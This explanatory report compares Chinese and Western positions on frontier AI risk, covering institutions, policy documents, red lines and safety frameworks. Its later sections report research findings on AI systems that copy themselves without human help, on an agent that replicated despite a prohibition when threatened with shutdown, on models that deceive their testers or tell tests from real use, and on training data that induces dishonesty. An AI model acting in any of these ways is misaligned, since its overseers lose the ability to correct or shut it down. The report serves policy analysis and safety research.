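# Where Chinese and Western positions on frontier AI risk agree and conflict

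## Who speaks for China and the West on AI risk

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not far behind. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. There is less agreement on how large the harm must be. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) puts one threshold at billions of dollars of damage, which fits both the top tier of China's natural-disaster emergency plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in a California law, Senate Bill 53.

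The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. The first is malicious use, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime and manipulation. The second is malfunctions, which range from unreliability to loss of control. The third is systemic risks, which are the broader effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

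Chinese scholars use the same scheme. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposed it as an agenda for the new US–China talks on AI, changing only the first group, which became misuse by "nonstate actors". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the purpose of the talks in much the same way. The narrower wording leaves out what the two states might do with AI themselves, which is probably part of why both find it easy to accept.

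### Who makes policy in China

Xi Jinping sets the general direction of China's position. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he asked countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Several officials and agencies below him share responsibility for AI. After Xi and President Trump met in May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, mapped their roles in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He reports that Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs the party commission above the internet regulator, a post Xi used to hold. Vice Premier He Lifeng handles economic relations with Washington and is Bessent's usual counterpart. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, apparently coordinates AI policy among the ministries,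 but the leadership has never made that role public and Sheehan could not tell how well the coordination works.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of China's binding AI rules. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which partly explains what the CAC has mostly looked for in AI models. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sits under the CAC and drafts technical standards and China's main official list of AI risks.

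The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI affairs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the ministry as lacking the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the planners or the army. So a Chinese diplomat's statement on AI risk is good evidence of China's diplomatic position but rather weak evidence of what a Chinese regulator will demand from DeepSeek.

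The role of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is less clear. Sheehan traces it to 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it had no chance of an invitation without an institute of its own. Agencies competed to own the new body, and the compromise was an association of existing institutions, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three well-connected people behind it: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The association does not test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. It is unclear whether the association has any power its members lacked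 before.

The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in early 2025 that seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. DeepSeek was missing from the second round that summer. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese firms that signed the international pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though it described compliance as patchy worldwide.

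Chinese academics are often more outspoken about extreme risks than any of these bodies, and their views are easily mistaken for the state's. Since 2019, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of Track II talks, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on those rounds, and in it Xiao reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. That is believable, but it is evidence of the experts' views, not their governments' positions.

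### Who makes policy in the West

The West has no common AI policy, and responsibility for US policy is itself divided. The White House sets direction through executive orders. The Treasury, under Secretary Bessent, leads the dialogue with China, which grew out of trade negotiations. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that Bessent's staff is small. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term that researchers reserve for AI far beyond human ability.

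The technical knowledge is elsewhere, in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The testing is voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political support is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of earlier work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the general problem that the people who can evaluate a frontier model often cannot decide anything about it, and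 finds the same gap in Beijing.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a government research body that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models in cooperation with their developers but does not regulate them.

### The documents that recur

| Document | Issued by | Date | Legal force |
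|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | CAC and other agencies | July 2023 | Binding on providers in China |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government, at the World AI Conference | July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (version 2.0: September 2025) | TC260, under CAC guidance | September 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
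| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Binding law |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| AI Action Plan | White House | July 2025 | Policy plan |
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | June 2, 2026 | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for developers |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11 | President Trump | June 5, 2026 | Binding on federal agencies |

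Xi's initiative and the action plan that followed are diplomatic documents, and neither contains instructions for Chinese developers. TC260's framework is the main text on frontier risk. Sheehan and Asia Society both worked from version 2.0, which lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

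TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks. It also makes promoting AI innovation its first priority, as a White House document might. It groups risks differently from Bengio's international report, separating dangers inherent in the technology, dangers in its application, and secondary effects on society. The inherent dangers include models that deceive their testers and countries that use export controls to cut off others' supply of chips and software. The international report has no heading for such export controls.

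In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may use. By Sheehan's account, version 2.0 still matters in practice because it already serves as the roadmap for batches of new technical standards. The CAC seems to prefer this approach. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that, after its rules on generative AI, the regulator was not rushing to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. China still issues binding rules on narrower subjects, such as the regulation on AI companions that took effect in July 2026, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

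Xiao counts the two American documents of June 2026 among the signs that both governments now take AI safety seriously. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a turn from careful governance towards fast adoption in defence and intelligence. Trump also used the memorandum to direct agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Those adversaries presumably include China.

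The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives Xiao limited support. It does set up a procedure in which a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities helps the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, Trump presents the policy as serving national security and "global AI dominance", and the word "safety" does not appear in the order. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the distinction can be lost in translation.

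### Agreement in words, in rules and in practice

Two governments can agree at three levels. The easiest by far is agreement in words, when their officials make similar statements. They agree in rules when they impose similar obligations, and in practice when they, or companies under their jurisdiction, behave similarly in ways that others can check.

The Chinese and US governments both test AI models before release, but the CAC requires registration and testing, while CAISI's testing is voluntary. The content of the tests differs even more. Sheehan writes that the CAC built its system mainly to protect existing controls on online content. The 2023 Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The NSA's benchmark, by contrast,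 measures advanced cyber capabilities. A model that criticises the Communist Party but cannot write an exploit could therefore fail in China and raise no concern in the US.

Observers disagree about how far Chinese regulators have moved on since then. Sheehan sees the CAC and its subordinate bodies widening their scope over the past two years to include risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous agents. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, found that the authorities were still mainly occupied with content and that the laboratories treated safety as a compliance obligation. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because on extreme risks the wider scope appears mostly in a voluntary framework and forthcoming standards. In practice, a Chinese official could not check much of the American testing either, because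 the NSA's benchmark is classified and CAISI's reports are on hold.

Western governments are split over whether they should be able to compel developers at all. In section 3(c) of his order, Trump ruled out reading it as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. European lawmakers, by contrast, used the AI Act to place systemic-risk obligations on the most capable general-purpose models, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into that class by default, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

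The EU is closer to China than to the US federal government in imposing binding rules on AI developers, but the rules themselves differ. European rules address large-scale harm, while Chinese rules have so far mostly addressed content. Developers don't need approval from the EU's AI Office before a release, whereas Asia Society describes the CAC's filing system as a pre-release approval requirement for generative AI services. Not every American legislature shares the White House's position either. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers in the state to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights.

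## What side-by-side comparisons of policy documents find

Governments often speak differently at summits than at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tries to compare what is said at home, using 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. It grades how closely the two countries agree on eight kinds of AI risk and 13 ways of governing AI. They agreed at least moderately on every risk except privacy. They agreed less on governance, with strong agreement on only two of the 13 approaches.

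### How the comparison worked

The researchers collected their documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June. They took government texts from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and from a 2023 report by Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the newsletter AI Safety in China. They used national documents, mostly from 2023 or later, and excluded international declarations, think-tank reports and court decisions. They made an exception for two draft Chinese AI laws proposed by scholars. They also included company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models, arguing that companies influence policy and that their papers show how rules work in practice.

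The categories came from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AGORA's staff label whole documents, but Siddiqui and colleagues labelled individual passages and could give one passage several labels. They also added one risk category, "dangerous capabilities", and one tool category, the use of AI to improve safety. Their labelling gave them 430 quotes to compare.

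Two of the researchers then graded each category independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding a subject in the same way, moderate if it showed some shared understanding with key differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance tools |
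|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Developing new rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing or registration |
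| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and test environments |

The two risks with strong overlap both concern ordinary product quality, a goal few if any governments would oppose. The US standards institute, NIST, defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry uses the term in much the same way.

A moderate grade for a tool often means that the two countries use it for different reasons. American companies promised the White House that they would submit to independent testing, partly because outsiders may catch what a developer misses. An Alibaba white paper treats an outside evaluator as an option for companies that can't do the work themselves. The researchers wrote up only the strong and moderate grades, so there is no such detail for the weak ones. Unfortunately, this leaves out input controls,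 which cover restrictions on data and computing power and are closely tied to the dispute over chips.

### Dangerous capabilities as a worked example

The category of dangerous capabilities comes closest to frontier risk. It covers abilities that could threaten national security on a large scale, including cyberattack, persuasion, autonomy or self-replication, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

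On weapons, the American evidence comes mainly from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It focuses on uplift, meaning how much more a model helps someone build a weapon than the internet already does. The Chinese evidence is thinner. In 2024, TC260 mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons in its safety standard for generative AI, then removed the passage in a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items it tested models for, but classed them as "content security", along with gambling and pornography. An American evaluator would therefore ask whether the model makes a weapon easier to build, while a Chinese one would ask whether the answer contains forbidden material. Siddiqui and colleagues still describe the overlap on weapons as "quite strong",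 which seems generous.

Chinese and US concerns about cyberattacks match less closely. Biden's order warned of autonomous cyber capabilities, while TC260 raised the possibility that AI could write malware. American officials also worried about strengthening their adversaries' cyber capabilities, and restricted investment abroad partly for that reason. OpenAI and other US laboratories flagged persuasion as a danger. Chinese documents hardly mentioned it, although Chinese regulators have long had special rules for algorithms that can mobilise the public. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of it in the US.

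Together, these passages fit the definition of moderate overlap. But the scale has no rule for combining a fairly close match on weapons with almost none on persuasion, and two stricter graders might have rated the overlap weak. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that such coding is interpretive. They relied on team review of uncertain passages and an editor's spot checks, and did not calculate how often their coders agreed.

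A more modest way to compare meanings is to print American and Chinese definitions side by side without scoring them. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua did this in a glossary of AI terms in national security, which they published in 2024 and updated in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

From their grades, Siddiqui and colleagues drew four sets of topics for talks:

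- Governments could discuss how to test for capabilities that matter to national security, and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies could work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, provided they stick to commercial product safety.
- Companies could work on tracing and watermarking AI-generated content, possibly through an existing American-led industry coalition.
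- Track II experts could compare notes on compute thresholds, model registration and the use of AI to evaluate AI.

The proposal for governments depends on a category in which the documents overlap only moderately, so the researchers cite Track II talks about red lines to argue that officials could agree on what to test for. They also concede that dialogue may not be most valuable in the areas where the two sides agree.

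### Whether a mention shows priority

Siddiqui and colleagues counted quotes by type of issuer but published no count of how often each side mentions each risk. They collected 241 Chinese quotes and 189 American ones. The US executive branch supplied 161 of the American quotes, or 85%. Chinese companies supplied 115 of the Chinese quotes, or 48%, and Chinese state agencies only 57. Many of the comparisons are therefore between the White House and Tencent or Alibaba. On the theft of model weights, for instance, the American quotes come mostly from Biden's order and the commitments companies made to the White House, while the Chinese quotes come mostly from a Tencent report and an industry white paper.

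Counting by risk wouldn't necessarily have helped, since longer documents produce more mentions. Researchers can at least measure how much attention each subject gets by using topic models, which statistically group words that tend to occur together. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) cites one such comparison of Chinese, EU and US policies, which found significant differences in priorities. That doesn't contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, because two governments can understand a risk in the same way but devote different amounts of space to it.

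A policy document may discuss a risk fully and still rank it low. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged in a safety report the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Someone coding the report for a comparison would probably have recorded that passage as a sign of shared concern. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), a speaker thought that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it.

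Expert surveys measure priorities directly, but so far they provide little evidence about China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as usual. But 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so the results largely reflect Western priorities.

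The survey is more useful for showing which risks the categories leave out. The experts rated competition between developers or states as severe as dangerous capabilities, and they also put the centralisation of power in their top five, but neither is among the eight risks that Siddiqui and colleagues compared. Omitting risks that come from rivalry will tend to make two rivals look closer than they are.

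Interviews suggest that views on one risk may divide Silicon Valley from other places, rather than China from the West. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. One described Chinese companies as "very application oriented". But several participants described similar doubts in Germany and the UK. The interviews provide limited data on differences between countries, and the remarks about China are second-hand.

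### From words to rules and practice

A policy document can mention AI safety without requiring anyone to act. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, and a Chinese standard on responding to AI emergencies refers only briefly to frontier risks. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that their method may miss how governments implement policies, so they recommend case studies and expert interviews as well.

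At least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These policies set out how companies will test and control their most capable models, and focus on weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that Chinese laboratories knew of such practices but had not systematically adopted them. It also cites AI Frontiers' observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations had since become more like American ones.

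Having a safety framework may not commit a company to much, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, and without an equivalent American count it can't show how large the gap in disclosure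 is between the two countries.

Other researchers test the models themselves. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform that Concordia AI launched in 2025 to track cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

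Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month. The 2026 edition counted 57 in April of that year, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Twenty of the 28 leading research groups in that edition were at universities, so the growth is only indirect evidence about companies or the state.

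Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that technical research on frontier safety is more established in the US, while China has more experience regulating AI. This view fits the other evidence better than a single ranking of which country takes safety more seriously.

### What has changed since 2024

President Trump rescinded Biden's order before Siddiqui and colleagues published, so the American side of the overlap on licensing and registration no longer applies. The order had required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. China already had a registry, but it was for services that could mobilise public opinion. Chinese oversight based on a model's computing power or capability had only been proposed, in draft laws by scholars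 and industry experts.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that US policy is more continuous than it looks. They point to standards-setting, chip export controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing, all of which had survived earlier changes of president. The 2026 talks support the last point. But continuity in how Washington deals with China doesn't show that the US government still holds the views on AI risk that the researchers coded.

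Chinese policy has also changed. The sample predates all three versions of TC260's safety framework. The latest version makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. A repeat of the study would probably find more Chinese material on autonomy and less US government material on almost everything except cyberattack.

A July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, is much more optimistic. According to GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the report drew on expert consultations in several regions. It identified four extreme risks that recur across national policies: cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, mass persuasion, and systems that their operators can't reliably control. Siddiqui and colleagues had found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a danger. Chinese thinking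 may have changed, but the think tank was also arguing for a global compact, which gave it a strong reason to look for common ground.

The leaders have since agreed on a point that neither comparison examined, that AI should be left as it is. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that before his September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Neither government agreed to slow AI development.

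## Red lines on self-replication, weapons help and deception

A red line names a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show or have, whatever the benefit. Agreeing on red lines is a harder test than describing a risk in similar terms in policy documents. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). No government appears to have adopted the list, but laboratories in China and the West have tested models for several of the capabilities on it.

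### The five Beijing lines

Among the signatories were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for research on neural networks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also has Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment laboratory at Peking University. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed these lines:

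| Red line | What the signatories ruled out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", or to create new systems at least as capable |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to "unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention |
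| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a model can cross them by becoming more capable, even if it never uses the ability. The power-seeking line concerns what a system does, and the weapons line concerns how much it helps someone. This difference matters a lot when researchers announce that a model has crossed a line.

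Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to dispute. The red line on deception has a worse problem, because a model that crosses it may also be able to hide this from its testers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The signatories knew that the red lines needed more work. They wanted researchers to develop tests for each one before models came close to it, and developers to carry the burden of proof. They also called for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Their most ambitious proposal was to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. That is far from current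 US policy, since President Trump's June 2026 order rules out even a domestic licence.

On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account, reports that the officials reacted with enthusiasm, but this reaction does not commit them to anything.

### The Global Call

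Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, in which scientists repeated the demand for red lines. A much larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, followed on September 22, 2025, timed for the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, and more than 200 people and 50 organisations backed it. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry among the supporters.

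Unlike the Beijing signatories, the campaigners did not commit to particular lines. *Global call for AI red lines* reports that they offered examples, including autonomous replication, lethal autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear warfare. It also distinguishes lines on AI *behaviours*, which a system should never show even on request, from lines on *uses*, such as mass surveillance or social scoring. A government can ban a use by punishing the people responsible, but a ban on a behaviour also requires someone to know how to build a system that reliably avoids it.

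The Future Society, a non-profit that helped launch the campaign, has since tried to specify what the red lines should cover. The topics in its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) include loss of control, cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction, but also critical infrastructure, military escalation and human rights. The longer list probably makes agreement harder, because Beijing has reasons to resist a line on surveillance and neither military will welcome lines on autonomous weapons.

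In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, no such agreement appeared close. Sheehan had judged in July that binding, enforceable US–China agreements were probably impossible for now.

### How a red line becomes a working rule

A developer can't apply a ban on self-replication until someone has settled which capability counts, how to test for it, what result crosses the line, and what the developer must do then. American developers worked through these questions first. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, traces the approach to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, credits METR with the basic idea.

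The Chinese version draws on the American one. In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* proposed a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold below the red line, and presented it as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI built yellow and red lines into their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, and they published version 2.0 in July 2026. Some of the similarity therefore comes from borrowing, although GCSP treats the similar frameworks in different countries as having emerged independently. The borrowing is still useful evidence that Chinese researchers found the American approach sensible.

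Biological weapons illustrate the four steps. One red line in the Shanghai framework is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, developers would check for this with tests such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. A model approaching the yellow line would need stronger protection and more oversight before work continued. Crossing the red line could stop its development or release.

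The weakest step is using test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A high score on biology questions doesn't show that someone with the model could make a weapon. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledge that for some risks they have no studies of how much a model helps real people, so they use benchmark scores instead.

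"Red line" also has a milder meaning in this literature than it had for the Beijing signatories, who wanted to make sure that nobody ever crossed one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines it as a threshold at which a developer must pause and work out how to make the system safe before continuing.

### Shanghai's lines and the American thresholds

The Shanghai framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green model with routine monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red one should stay suspended until its developer has reduced the risk. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The framework defines red lines as unacceptable *outcomes*, and assesses how close a model is to crossing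 one based on where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do.

The American companies define their thresholds mainly by capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several policies, including the 2025 versions from Anthropic (version 2.2), OpenAI (version 2) and Google DeepMind (version 3.0). All three had thresholds for help with weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training.

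A company could normally still release a model that crossed such a threshold. Anthropic had to apply stricter security and safeguards. OpenAI required sufficient safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development as well for one at its "Critical" level. Google DeepMind likewise tied its "critical capability levels" to extra protection. Most of these thresholds therefore resemble Shanghai's yellow lines more than its red ones, so a Chinese "red" should not be treated as equivalent to an American "High".

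American developers treated deception less precisely than weapons. OpenAI listed models that hide their abilities from testers as a subject for further research but set no threshold. Google DeepMind was developing an approach to models that might use their reasoning to get around human control. The Shanghai researchers did set zones for deception, and in 2025 they placed several reasoning models in the yellow zone. In 2026 Liu and colleagues found that flawed material in just 1–5% of a model's additional training data was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.

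The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further differences among company policies, including how often companies test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or delete the model. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) were more critical. They found that xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying how crossing them would trigger any safeguard, and that outside reviews of frontier models were far from independent. The policies also change quickly. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how, by June 2026, OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older policy.

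The red lines also differ in who has to follow them. The American companies wrote their policies for themselves, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote theirs as a model for others, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have no duty to use it.

### Self-replication, step by step

Self-replication is the line on which Chinese laboratories have published the most striking results. It is also where the gap between the two sides' rules is widest:

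| Step | Shanghai framework | American companies, 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An agent sets up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | OpenAI names autonomous replication and adaptation; Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on related abilities, such as automating AI research |
| Test | The agent must keep a service running, and copying itself is one way to do so | Mostly separate tests of the skills involved |
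| Threshold | Yellow for early warnings, red for an unacceptable outcome | None for replication itself |
| Response | Yellow: stronger safeguards. Red: suspension | OpenAI: more research. The others: safeguards if a model reaches a related threshold |

On paper, the Chinese framework is stricter on self-replication. Anthropic had a replication threshold in its first policy but replaced it in 2024, mainly with thresholds on AI research.

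### What the tests found

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two AI systems could already copy themselves without human help. One ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI and Google had placed their flagship models, which were more capable than these two, at the lowest risk level for self-replication. The Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methodology.

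The team explained the discrepancy in a second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Other evaluators had split self-replication into smaller tasks and found that models lacked the planning, creativity or persistence to finish some of them. The Fudan researchers gave their systems the whole task and checked whether a copy existed at the end.

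Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported less alarming results from a different kind of test. It evaluated 18 models, including the two that Fudan had tested, and found none in the red zone for any risk. On self-replication, most models were green and several reasoning models were yellow. In the self-replication test, the agent had to keep an online service working as demand rose, and nobody told it to copy itself. The researchers watched whether it did so anyway and whether it stayed within limits.

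In a later summary of the experiment, Liu and colleagues reported that larger models within a family carried more risk, but some highly capable models stayed entirely within their limits. A threat of shutdown could make an agent start replicating again despite a prohibition. They also described reasoning models as generally more restrained, which seems to conflict with the earlier report, where the models rated yellow were reasoning models. Those models may have been exceptions.

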